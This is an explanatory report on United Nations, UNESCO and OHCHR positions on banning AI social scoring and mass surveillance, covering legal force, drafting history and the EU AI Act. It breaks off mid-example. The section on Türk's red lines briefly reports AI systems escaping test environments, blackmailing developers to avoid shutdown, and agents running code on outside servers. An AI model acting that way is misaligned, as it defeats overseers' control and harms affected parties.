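# UN and UNESCO positions on banning social scoring and mass surveillance by AI

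## Who speaks for the United Nations on AI, and what their texts can bind

Several parts of the United Nations want governments to stop or refrain from using artificial intelligence (AI) for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, told its member countries that AI should not be used for either purpose. The UN human rights office (the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, or OHCHR) has asked states to outlaw some systems and suspend others. In 2024 the UN's member countries agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a broad political text on digital technology.

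Some of the speakers are assemblies of governments, one is an official, and others are individuals who speak only for themselves, so their texts do not form a single "UN position". None of their texts on AI is a treaty. The treaty that protects privacy in most of the world dates from 1966 and does not mention AI.

### The terms

Neither UNESCO nor OHCHR defined social scoring in 2021. The term usually means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse because of the rating. For example, a city might take points off residents for unpaid fines and then move low scorers to the back of the queue for public housing. Read literally, this definition also includes a bank's credit scoring, so what a ban would cover depends a good deal on who defines the term.

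Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on whole populations or crowds without grounds to suspect each person. For example, cameras in a railway station may compare every passing face with a police database. Tapping one suspect's phone under a judge's warrant is targeted surveillance.

A ban permanently prohibits a use or a system, such as a law that forbids public offices to score citizens. A moratorium suspends sale or use until stated safeguards exist. For example, a city council might switch off the police force's face recognition until outside auditors have measured how often it picks the wrong person. A red line is an agreed limit on what people may use AI for, or on what an AI system may be able to do. It could forbid employers to use AI to read their workers' emotions, or forbid AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers without being asked.

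### Governments, officials and individuals

UNESCO has its own constitution and its own members. Its highest body, the General Conference, consists of government delegations with one vote each. Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the Conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, which is a treaty, but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the Conference adopted on 23 November 2021, is the weaker kind of text. In it, the Conference asks Member States to apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", passing legislation where necessary.

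UNESCO recommendations are voluntary, but members still have duties under them. Every member must submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the session's close, and the Conference considers governments' reports on what they have done. According to *UNESCO instruments*, a guide from the advocacy group Right to Education, states also have a political and moral obligation to obey such recommendations. That may be so, but no court enforces that obligation, and the constitution bars UNESCO from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic. UNESCO can offer help, and in 2024 it assisted 60 of its members in working the Recommendation's principles into national law and policy.

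The reach of UNESCO's text also depends on which states are members. The United States was outside UNESCO when the Conference adopted the text, rejoined in 2023 and gave notice of withdrawal again in July 2025. Under UNESCO's rules, withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after notice, so the country is due to leave at the end of 2026.

The UN Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner for Human Rights with the approval of the General Assembly. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, held the post from 2018 to 2022, and Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, followed her. Governments commission some of the High Commissioner's reports but do not vote on them, so the wording can be sharper than delegates would accept. The Human Rights Council, for example, requested OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the main statement of the office's position on AI.

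A state does not break the law merely by ignoring a recommendation in such a report. Much of the 2021 report, however, is legal argument about what states have already promised by treaty. Where that argument is right, the treaty itself requires its parties to act on it.

The Human Rights Council (47 states elected by the General Assembly) and the General Assembly (all 193 Member States) speak for governments. Their resolutions can direct the UN's own work, such as by ordering a report or setting up a body, but they are only recommendations to states. The Security Council has the power to impose duties on countries generally. Resolutions are still good evidence of what governments are willing to support. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI, which asked states to refrain from using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Governments were thus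 backing language close to what Bachelet's office had used in 2021. The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, is also non-binding.

The Human Rights Council appoints independent experts called special rapporteurs, who are unpaid, follow one subject or country each, and work in their own name. They investigate, publish and write to governments. The rapporteur on extreme poverty warned of a "digital welfare dystopia" in which states use data-matching to expose and punish people on benefits. He raised similar concerns with Ireland in a 2020 letter about a digital services card, and Ireland answered. Rapporteurs cannot compel governments to act, and sometimes they get no reply. Their influence is slower. OHCHR notes, for example, that both the rapporteur on freedom of expression and the High Commissioner have called for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance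 technology.

In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to the temporary High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. They served in a personal capacity, so the government officials among them did not commit their governments. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is advice to the UN and its member states.

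These bodies also cite one another. When OHCHR called in September 2021 for a ban on social scoring by governments, it cited UNESCO's Recommendation, then still a draft, among its sources. Such repetition can help lead to law, but it can also make one non-binding sentence look like several independent findings.

### Article 17, the rule that does bind

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, legally binds the states that join it. Article 17 protects everyone from "arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" (United Nations, 1966). Almost all of the Covenant's protection against AI surveillance depends on the words "arbitrary" and "unlawful".

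The Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its members are 18 independent experts elected by the parties to the treaty, whereas the Human Rights Council is a separate body of governments. *HRC General Comment No. 16* (1988) takes the view that the right to privacy must be protected against private parties as well as state authorities. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, draws a multi-part test of necessity and proportionality from the Committee's comments and decisions.

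1. The interference must be lawful. There has to be a law, and it must set out in detail the precise circumstances in which the police may use the cameras. A memo from the police chief is not enough. The law itself must also fit the aims of the Covenant, so a parliament cannot cure an abuse by voting for it.
2. It must serve a legitimate aim. Finding a violent fugitive would count. Listing who travels to opposition rallies would not.
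3. It must be necessary for that aim. The city has to establish that the cameras can actually do the job, which for a system with many false matches is an open question.
4. It must be proportionate. The importance of the aim goes on one side of the scale, and on the other goes the effect on everybody who walks through the station, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to look for.
5. It must be the least intrusive option. If officers with photographs would achieve the same result equally well, the city has to use officers with photographs.
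6. It must leave the essence of the right intact. OHCHR cites the Court of Justice of the European Union, which found that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of respect for private life.

In OHCHR's view, requiring telecommunications companies to keep everyone's communications data indiscriminately fails the test, and so does demanding biometric identification from welfare recipients who have no alternative. States must also consider the surveillance they already have before adding more, since the combined effect may be intolerable even if each measure is acceptable on its own.

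A government can also pass the test. Two of the Committee decisions that OHCHR cites for it went opposite ways. In *Van Hulst v. Netherlands* the Committee accepted the interception of a man's calls with his lawyer. In *Madhewoo v. Mauritius*, on fingerprints for a national identity card, it found a violation. Unlike a ban, Article 17 lets a government defend each system on its merits, and the person under surveillance may wait years for the outcome.

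A Dutch court applied the same reasoning to a system not far from social scoring. According to OHCHR, the system let central and local authorities combine data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance to detect welfare fraud, and it targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods. The court banned it for infringing the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty with a similar test, and the ruling was enforceable in the Netherlands.

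Besides protecting privacy, the Covenant prohibits discrimination by race, religion, political opinion, property and other status, so a scoring scheme that marks people down on such grounds conflicts with its articles on equality. States must also protect people from intrusion by companies, normally through legislation. Companies are not parties to the Covenant, but OHCHR says they have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed these principles unanimously, but they are not a treaty.

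The Covenant had 175 parties on 26 March 2026, according to the page *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* from the Centre for International Law in Singapore. Oman was the latest to join, and the treaty took effect there on 10 February 2026, according to the notice in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2025). The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists no new party after Oman up to mid-August in the change log of its entry *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*.

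China is the most important state that has not ratified the Covenant. Its ambassador signed on 5 October 1998, according to *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Signing obliges a state not to defeat a treaty's purpose but does not bind it to the specific provisions, as *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, published in 2014 by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, explains. The Covenant does still apply in Hong Kong and Macau, as it did before their handovers. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia are also outside the Covenant. *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a list from the UN refugee agency UNHCR last updated in July 2024, shows all four as non-parties, and none has joined since. China did take part in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation, which names social scoring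 but lacks the Covenant's legal force.

The Covenant also has limits for states that have joined it. The United States ratified it in 1992 with a declaration that keeps people from suing on the treaty directly in American courts. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only if their state has accepted a separate protocol, which 116 states had done by December 2025, and the Committee's findings are not court judgments. States may also suspend the right to privacy in a public emergency. Ukraine has done this because of its wartime rules of criminal procedure. A January 2025 notice in Verdragenbank lists Article 17 among the provisions affected, and the latest extension of martial law on record there ran for 90 days from 2 August 2026.

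### The main texts since 2021

General Assembly resolution 79/325, the last entry below, set up a scientific panel on AI and a series of intergovernmental talks that continue into 2026 and 2027.

| Date | Text | Who speaks | Legal force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | *The right to privacy in the digital age* | OHCHR, under Bachelet | Non-binding report that interprets binding law | Ban AI that cannot comply with human rights law; suspend high-risk systems |
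| November 2021 | *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | UNESCO's General Conference (governments) | Non-binding; members must submit it to national authorities | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | General Assembly (governments) | Non-binding | Refrain from AI that cannot comply with human rights law |
| September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity* | Advisory body (39 individuals) | Advice | Proposals for international AI governance |
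| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | General Assembly (governments) | Non-binding | Shared commitments on digital technology and AI |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | General Assembly (governments) | Directs the UN's own work; no new duties on AI use | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue, with a first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 |

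## UNESCO's 2021 sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance

In the last sentence of paragraph 26 of its Recommendation, which opens with the words "In particular", UNESCO states its position on both uses: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The General Conference put this sentence under the principle "Proportionality and Do No Harm".

Under that principle, nobody should do more with AI than a legitimate aim requires. Anyone who chooses an AI system should be able to show that the method is proportionate to the aim, does not violate human rights, suits the context and rests on sound science. Where a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, a human should make the final decision. The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance follows these requirements.

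This placement leaves it unclear whether the sentence is a ban or only an example of what the proportionality test rules out.

### Ban or example

The best argument for reading the sentence as a ban is that it has no exceptions. It comes at the end of paragraph 26, and other paragraphs do qualify their rules. Paragraph 36 advises against leaving life and death decisions to AI systems "as a rule", and paragraph 73 lets people erase their personal data "except for certain circumstances". The conditions just before the sentence also rule out disproportionate methods already, so the members hardly needed to add it if they meant only that disproportionate scoring is wrong. Paragraph 57 gives governments a way to carry out a ban. It says public authorities should assess the AI systems they have or plan to adopt, and prohibit the use of any that would violate the state's human rights obligations.

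UNESCO presented the sentence as a ban. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who spoke for the Recommendation, said in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, but she named no country or company. The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) also welcomed the sentence as a call for prohibition in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021).

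A government lawyer could still plausibly argue that the sentence only illustrates the balancing test. "In particular" normally introduces an example of what came before it. Under paragraph 11, states may limit rights if the limits have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 62 is written on the assumption that police forces and welfare offices will buy AI, and recommends independent oversight of it. Paragraph 72 recommends privacy safeguards that address "concerns such as surveillance", which looks like advice on how to manage surveillance. The verbs also support this reading, since AI "must not" violate human rights but "should not" be used for scoring. Paragraph 140 adds that the Recommendation is to be read as a whole. On this view, a government that scanned every face in its capital for a week after a bombing could argue that it had complied with the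 text.

The sentence is better read as a ban, though only slightly. Paragraphs 62 and 72 are consistent with a ban, because police who never watch whole crowds may still use AI to search one suspect's phone, and someone should oversee that. The document uses "should" throughout, so the word is weak evidence against a ban. "In particular" is stronger evidence, but the preceding sentence concerns human control over grave decisions, and scoring is not an obvious example of that. Paragraph 11 is the hardest to reconcile with a ban, because it covers "any possible limitations" on rights "in all cases", and no court could rule that a government had misread it.

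Even on the weaker reading, the Recommendation gives governments no new freedom. Under paragraph 141, nobody may treat it as approval for acts contrary to human rights, so a state that has joined the Covenant must still satisfy the necessity and proportionality test.

### How the sentence got in

The 24 independent specialists whom UNESCO's Director-General appointed in March 2020 began the drafting, but they did not write the sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance. Their May text, *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), had a milder paragraph 26. It required that an AI method not have an "excessive" negative effect on the document's values, so it allowed some negative effect.

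A public consultation then drew more than 50,000 comments. In the September revision, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the experts deleted "excessive" and added human control over life and death decisions. The draft still mentioned neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. Its paragraph on self-assessment by public authorities lacked the later instruction to prohibit unlawful systems, and its paragraph on privacy safeguards did not mention surveillance.

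Governments had until the end of 2020 to comment, and 48 did. UNESCO's staff worked the comments in during January and February and sent the result to Member States in March 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). GPD criticised that draft in some detail in an April comment, which has the same title as its later one. It quoted the clause on life and death decisions in its old form and did not mention social scoring or mass surveillance. A human rights group would probably have noticed a sentence on those uses if the draft had contained one. By August, GPD was describing the reference to both uses as additional language. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the version that government experts approved on 25 June, contains the sentence in exactly the words that the General Conference later adopted. The sentence was therefore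 probably added during the negotiations between April and June.

For those negotiations, UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) counts about 300 participants from 102 Member States and 49 observers. The opening session in April got through only a small part of the text, so the delegates moved everything from paragraph 26 onwards into informal consultations. There, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in more than 40 hours of meetings over three weeks.

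The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, names neither a sponsor nor an opponent of the sentence, though she names dissenters on many other points. For example, Russia and Iran wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Japan wanted to keep open the question of legal personality for AI. States that lost an argument often asked her to note their concern, so her silence suggests that no government cared enough to go on record against the sentence in June. It is weaker evidence about the informal meetings, where delegates withdrew many amendments that found no support.

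The idea may have come from the European Commission's AI law, which was proposed on 21 April 2021, five days before UNESCO's talks opened. The proposal included a ban on social scoring by public authorities, and GPD noticed the similarity in August. The timing is consistent with this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence for it.

Two other disputes help show how much the governments thought they were giving up. The United Kingdom and Singapore accepted privacy as a right but preferred the older formula, which protects people only from "arbitrary interference" with it and so leaves more room for interference that a state can justify. Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought them unnecessary, since everyone knew the text was non-binding, but all agreed to add them. UNESCO's members then cited the voluntary basis as a reason not to weaken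 the wording any further in the next paragraph of the preamble, on the role of business. The voluntary basis may also have made the sentence on scoring and surveillance easier to accept, since governments can more readily agree to a categorical rule when they remain free not to apply it.

At the General Conference in November, Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments. None changed the substance, according to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022) by Japan's communications ministry (総務省). All 193 members adopted the text, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States, which was not a member at the time, had followed the talks only as an observer.

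### What counts as social scoring

Paragraph 2 of the Recommendation explains at length what AI systems, their life cycle and "AI actors" are, but the Recommendation does not explain what social scoring or mass surveillance is. A reader cannot tell whether the sentence covers scores made by private companies, whether a score has to harm anybody, or how many people a camera network must watch to count as mass surveillance.

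European Union law is far more exact about scoring. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied to this practice since 2 February 2025, prohibits anyone from selling or using an AI system for social scoring as the Act describes it. The system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time. It must do so on the basis of their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, including characteristics that the system merely infers or predicts. And the score must lead to bad treatment of one of two kinds:

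- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated;
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

Either kind is enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, but the final law covers companies as well.

A city could give every household 100 points, then take off ten for an unpaid fine and five for each late rent payment to the municipal housing office. An AI model could then predict which households are likely to miss payments and lower their scores further. Families with fewer than 70 points would go to the back of the queue for places at popular schools.

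This is social scoring in the ordinary sense of the words, and under paragraph 26 the city should not do it. The mayor could reply that the scheme is a "responsible payment programme" with a legitimate aim, and no definition in the Recommendation would prove the mayor wrong. The mayor has a much weaker defence under the EU AI Act. The model is an AI system, it rates households on their behaviour over time, and a place at the back of the queue is unfavourable treatment. The data came from fines and rent, which have nothing to do with school admissions, so the ban applies even if the penalty is mild. The scheme would probably be disproportionate too, because the children did not miss the payments.

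Small changes to the scheme alter the answer:

| What the city does | UNESCO's paragraph 26 | Article 5 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI-adjusted score to allocate school places | Should not happen | Banned, because the contexts are unrelated |
| Uses AI to predict who will not pay a fine, and refuses those people payment by instalments | Unclear without a definition | Probably allowed, if the refusal is justified and proportionate |
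| Deducts fixed points without any AI, then allocates school places | Probably outside the sentence, which concerns AI systems | Probably outside the ban, for the same reason |

The EU rule in the second row contains a balancing test, so a precise ban does not always end arguments about proportionality. The same applies to a bank's credit score. The Act generally treats AI for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, so lenders may use it under strict conditions. Few governments are likely to read UNESCO's sentence as forbidding credit scoring. The last row matters more in practice, because a city can do most of the harm with a fixed tariff and a spreadsheet, and its residents would then have to rely on privacy, equality or education law.

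The Act's ban is also legally binding, unlike UNESCO's sentence. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides to what extent it fines its public authorities, so the city might not be fined, but its scheme would still be unlawful.

The definition of mass surveillance is similarly open to dispute. Police who check every face in a railway station against a list of wanted people can call the operation targeted, and nothing in UNESCO's text rules out that description. The EU also left the general question open and regulated particular techniques instead. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* noted that the EU's 2021 proposal included exceptions to its restriction on biometric identification in public.

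### China's vote and its social credit system

China's support for the sentence surprised AI ethicists, according to Biometric Update's *AI ethics keeps getting more complex and surprising*. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance.

No computer in China gives every citizen a score, and the popular belief that one does explains part of the surprise. "Social credit" covers many separate records, blacklists and local experiments, and much of it concerns whether companies pay taxes and obey regulations. The best-known penalty for individuals comes from the courts, which publish lists of people who fail to obey a judgment, usually to pay a debt, even though they could. Those people cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and they cannot pay for their children to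 attend expensive private schools. The school restriction is uncomfortably close to the imaginary city's rule on school places, although it starts from a court judgment rather than a running total of points.

Some Chinese cities have scored their residents with points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident at 1,000 and adjusted the total for good and bad conduct. Such schemes are the closest to social scoring as most people understand it, but they are local. In March 2025 the central leadership issued 23 measures for developing the social credit system, none of which introduces a national score for citizens. The measures aim to make records on businesses, public bodies and individuals more uniform, and to base penalties more clearly on published rules.

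Most of China's social credit system consists of keeping records and sharing them between offices, which an ordinary database can do. UNESCO's sentence covers only AI systems, so China could vote for the part about social scoring without having to dismantle much. The part about mass surveillance is harder to reconcile with Chinese practice, because police there widely use face recognition on public cameras. Beijing's easiest defence would be that police use the cameras to find offenders, and the lack of a definition of mass surveillance leaves that defence open.

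### Who checks

In the announcement reproduced in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, promised that the organisation would ask members to report regularly on their progress. UNESCO also undertook to develop a readiness assessment, which helps a government judge how well its laws, institutions and skills equip it to apply the Recommendation, and an ethical impact assessment, which examines a particular AI system's likely effects on people's rights and society.

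The paragraphs that set up these tools do not require anyone to ask whether a government uses AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Members are to monitor their "policies, programmes and mechanisms" on AI ethics, so a government could describe its new AI strategy and ethics commission in full and leave out its camera network. Accepting UNESCO's help also does not show that a member has given up either practice.

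The negotiators also weakened the checks. In September 2020 UNESCO's experts had proposed an index comparing countries' policies on AI ethics, which could have embarrassed the worst performers, but the adopted text has no index. The experts had also wanted public authorities to open their impact assessments to the public. The final version adds "where appropriate", which a police force could easily use to keep an assessment secret. UNESCO now offers the tools only to "interested" members. Even so, Russia reserved its position, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that such a long section on it was premature.

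An impact assessment could still help in the imaginary city. Under paragraph 50 it should identify effects on human rights, particularly those of vulnerable people, and under paragraph 53 it should include outside review. A competent reviewer would soon notice that poor families were losing school places. But such an assessment weighs benefits against risks, so it fits the reading of paragraph 26 as a balancing test better than the reading of it as a ban. Under a ban, the city would first need to ask whether its scheme is social scoring and, if so, drop it without weighing its benefits. GPD also worried that ethical assessments might draw attention away from assessments based purely on human rights.

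## The UN human rights office: ban what cannot comply, suspend what is risky

Two months before UNESCO's General Conference adopted paragraph 26, Michelle Bachelet's office published a position that covers far more than social scoring and mass surveillance. The office asks for stricter limits on AI systems that conflict more seriously with human rights law.

### The three demands of 2021

OHCHR asks states to do three separate things:

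1. Ban AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with international human rights law. States should do so expressly, and no safeguard would lift the ban.
2. Suspend the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights until adequate safeguards are in place.
3. Suspend the use of remote biometric recognition in public places, which means identifying people at a distance by face, gait or another bodily feature, until the authorities meet a list of conditions.

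The press often merged the call for a ban with the call for a moratorium. DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021) opened with a call to halt technologies that curtail human rights "until measures are in place", without mentioning the permanent ban. It also described OHCHR as singling out systems that use facial recognition to rank people on their behaviour, although facial recognition and social scoring are separate subjects in the UN text. Later, it correctly reported that Bachelet wanted social scoring by governments prohibited. The difference between a ban and a suspension matters to a company that sells such systems, because it can repair a suspended product and bring it back.

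The conditions for lifting the third suspension are the most detailed part of the position. OHCHR took the last five from advice it had given in 2020 about facial recognition at protests:

- The authorities can demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards.
- They can also demonstrate that the system has no significant accuracy problems and no discriminatory effects.
- They carry out human rights due diligence, meaning continuous work to find, prevent and remedy harm to people's rights, before they deploy the system and for as long as they use it.
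- An independent body oversees the system, and the state considers requiring that body's approval before each use.
- Strict laws govern what the police may collect, keep and analyse, including the numerical templates that software makes from faces.
- The public knows who supplied the system and how accurate it is, and has had a chance to comment.
- The police ask their private suppliers to carry out due diligence too, and to design the product with data protection and equal treatment in mind.

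A capable police force could conceivably meet all seven conditions. Elsewhere in the same document, however, OHCHR wants the suspension of risky technology to last until its use "cannot violate human rights". No force could promise that, since an officer can misuse any camera. The list of conditions is the better guide to what the office wants, because it appears in the recommendations to states. But the suspension it describes lasts "at least until" the conditions are met, so a state may wait longer.

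OHCHR says that social scoring of individuals by governments "should be banned", along with AI systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds. It says this in one sentence of its discussion of regulation, and its recommendations do not mention social scoring. The call is the office's own, though a footnote cites UNESCO's draft, the European Union and an expert report to the Council of Europe as support.

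That sentence is narrower than UNESCO's because it covers only governments, but unlike UNESCO's, it gives a legal reason. The sentence before it concerns uses of AI that inherently conflict with the prohibition of discrimination, so OHCHR seems to regard social scoring mainly as a form of unequal treatment. A mayor who took points off every household with an unpaid fine could argue that the rule was the same for everybody, but would still have to explain why poor families lost most of the points and pass the necessity and proportionality test.

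OHCHR addresses particular surveillance techniques, such as the blanket storage of communications data, rather than calling for a ban on mass surveillance by name. It also recommends export controls on surveillance technology that buyers might use against journalists or human rights defenders.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The office's first concern is the use of data to infer things people never disclosed. OHCHR explains that, with the right data, an analyst can estimate how many people in a neighbourhood attend a certain place of worship and roughly when they get up. AI tools can also infer a person's health or political leanings. An official or a computer may act on these inferences even though they are only probabilities.

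Small error rates also do great harm when a system processes millions of people. OHCHR mentions an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing or predicting COVID-19 risks, none of which was fit for clinical use. Those tools were built hurriedly in an emergency, so they are poor evidence about the accuracy of today's systems, but the point about scale does not depend on them. In policing, an error can lead to a search or an arrest, so OHCHR argues that an AI prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion.

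People harmed by such errors often cannot find out what went wrong, because some systems are hard to explain and governments and companies deliberately keep others secret. OHCHR accepts that AI need not be completely opaque. It advises states to avoid systems that could seriously harm people's rights and that nobody can properly audit.

The last concern is that people may stay away from a protest if they know the cameras can identify them. This is the hardest concern for the police to answer, because more accurate cameras frighten more people. In 2020 the office told states never to use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters, with no exception for accurate systems. Most of the conditions for lifting the 2021 suspension concern accuracy, fairness and supervision, so a city could meet them all and still deter people from protesting.

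### Türk's red lines

Volker Türk at first kept to Bachelet's position. In July 2023 he told a Human Rights Council event that facial recognition could turn into mass surveillance of public spaces and repeated that states must ban or suspend AI that cannot comply with human rights law.

Türk's emphasis was different at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. When Sharma (2026), in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, asked him which guardrails were most urgent, he said companies should assess the effects on human rights when they design, launch and market AI tools, much as drug makers test a medicine before they sell it. He warned that developers who neglect the risks may create something like Frankenstein's monster. Neither surveillance nor a ban on any use of AI comes up in the published interview, but UN News edited it for length and may have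 cut such remarks.

OHCHR raised prohibition again in a report on human rights due diligence, published on 18 June 2026. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* points out that the report treats due diligence as an obligation of states, not merely as a compliance tool for companies. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a state that cannot effectively mitigate a system's risks should refrain from deploying it or prohibit its use altogether. OHCHR considers this most relevant to policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military.

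The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists mass surveillance among the harms the June report describes. It adds that the office invokes the precautionary principle, which lets a government act without proof of harm.

The 2021 ban was for AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The 2026 advice also seems to cover systems that some governments could use in compliance with that law but the government that wants them could not. For example, a police force with no outside supervisor might have to give up software that a well-supervised force could keep. The obvious weakness is that the government will usually judge for itself whether it has mitigated the risks. OHCHR tries to make that judgement easier to challenge by recommending public registers of government AI systems, independent audits, published impact assessments and a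 right to human review, as CADE reports.

In *HRC63*, his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Türk (2026) called on countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines". He did not list any. His examples of "AI that is too powerful" were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail developers to avoid being switched off.

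The first example had a recent precedent. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled environment and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. A spokeswoman for Türk's office referred to the incident and said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

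An AI system may itself be able to escape or commit blackmail, whereas people use AI for scoring and surveillance. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) drew the same contrast with European law, whose bans all concern how people apply AI to other people.

In a later passage on repression, Türk called digital surveillance an increasingly powerful tool in several countries, including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, but he did not connect it to the red lines. He still supported banning some uses of AI, and in the same speech he joined calls for an urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement.

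A week later, on 14 September, he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers. He wanted the countries that host the leading companies to make those companies report serious incidents, to verify what their AI can do and to mandate human rights due diligence, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The rights he considered under threat included privacy, life, food, health and security. The letter targeted "advanced, frontier AI models", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), while police cameras generally run on much simpler software.

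Türk's red lines of September 2026 therefore concern what AI systems can do, as far as he described them. In that speech he still condemned surveillance as an abuse, but he did not include it among the red lines or ask governments to stop scanning crowds. He could have followed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign that gave both mass surveillance and social scoring as possible examples, as The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported. The omission does not mean that he had withdrawn the demands of 2021, since his office had recommended prohibitions only three months before the speech.

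### A named ban or a case-by-case test

OHCHR uses both named bans and a case-by-case test of necessity and proportionality. In its view, the test may show that certain measures "must not be taken" at all, and states should then prohibit them.

Someone still has to decide whether a system can comply with human rights law, and a police chief who has just bought one is unlikely to decide that it cannot. A general ban on unlawful AI adds little by itself, because unlawful surveillance is already unlawful. A sentence in the preamble of UN General Assembly resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, has the same problem. It recognises that certain applications of new technology are "not compatible" with human rights law but does not name any.

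The reasons for naming them are largely practical. Residents can tell from a short list whether their city has broken it, without first obtaining the software's error rates. The city also decides before it has spent its money, when saying no is easiest.

Banning practices by name requires definitions, though, and such bans tend to have exceptions. In 2025, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's independent experts on business and human rights complained that AI regulation lacks universal standards with agreed definitions and that "the exceptions are broad". The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) gives examples. The EU AI Act bans certain systems but lets companies export them, so a European firm could build a scoring system that is banned in the EU and sell it elsewhere. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the first binding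 one in the field, exempts national security and defence, where a good deal of mass surveillance takes place.

Exceptions to a ban can also bring back the case-by-case test. The EU prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets member countries allow it for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance and consider whether it is necessary and proportionate.

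Banning a specific practice works best when its purpose is harmful. A ban on governments rating citizens in order to treat some of them worse would not block any harmless use, and neither would a ban on police identifying peaceful protesters. Facial recognition is harder to ban this way, because the same camera can be used to find a murderer or to track down a trade unionist.

### Live facial recognition in a city's stations

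Police in a hypothetical city want cameras at every entrance to its railway stations, which handle a million passengers a day. Software would turn each face into a template, compare it with a list of 10,000 wanted suspects and alert an officer to any likely match. It would delete all other templates immediately.

The police could point to London. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025 records 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or about one arrest for every 3,300 faces. Two years earlier, Britain's National Physical Laboratory had tested the kind of software the force uses. With a list of 10,000 people and one common setting, the software picked out 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 of the others. The police would add that no officer can remember 10,000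 faces, that an innocent passenger loses only a fraction of a second of privacy, and that each arrest may spare somebody a crime.

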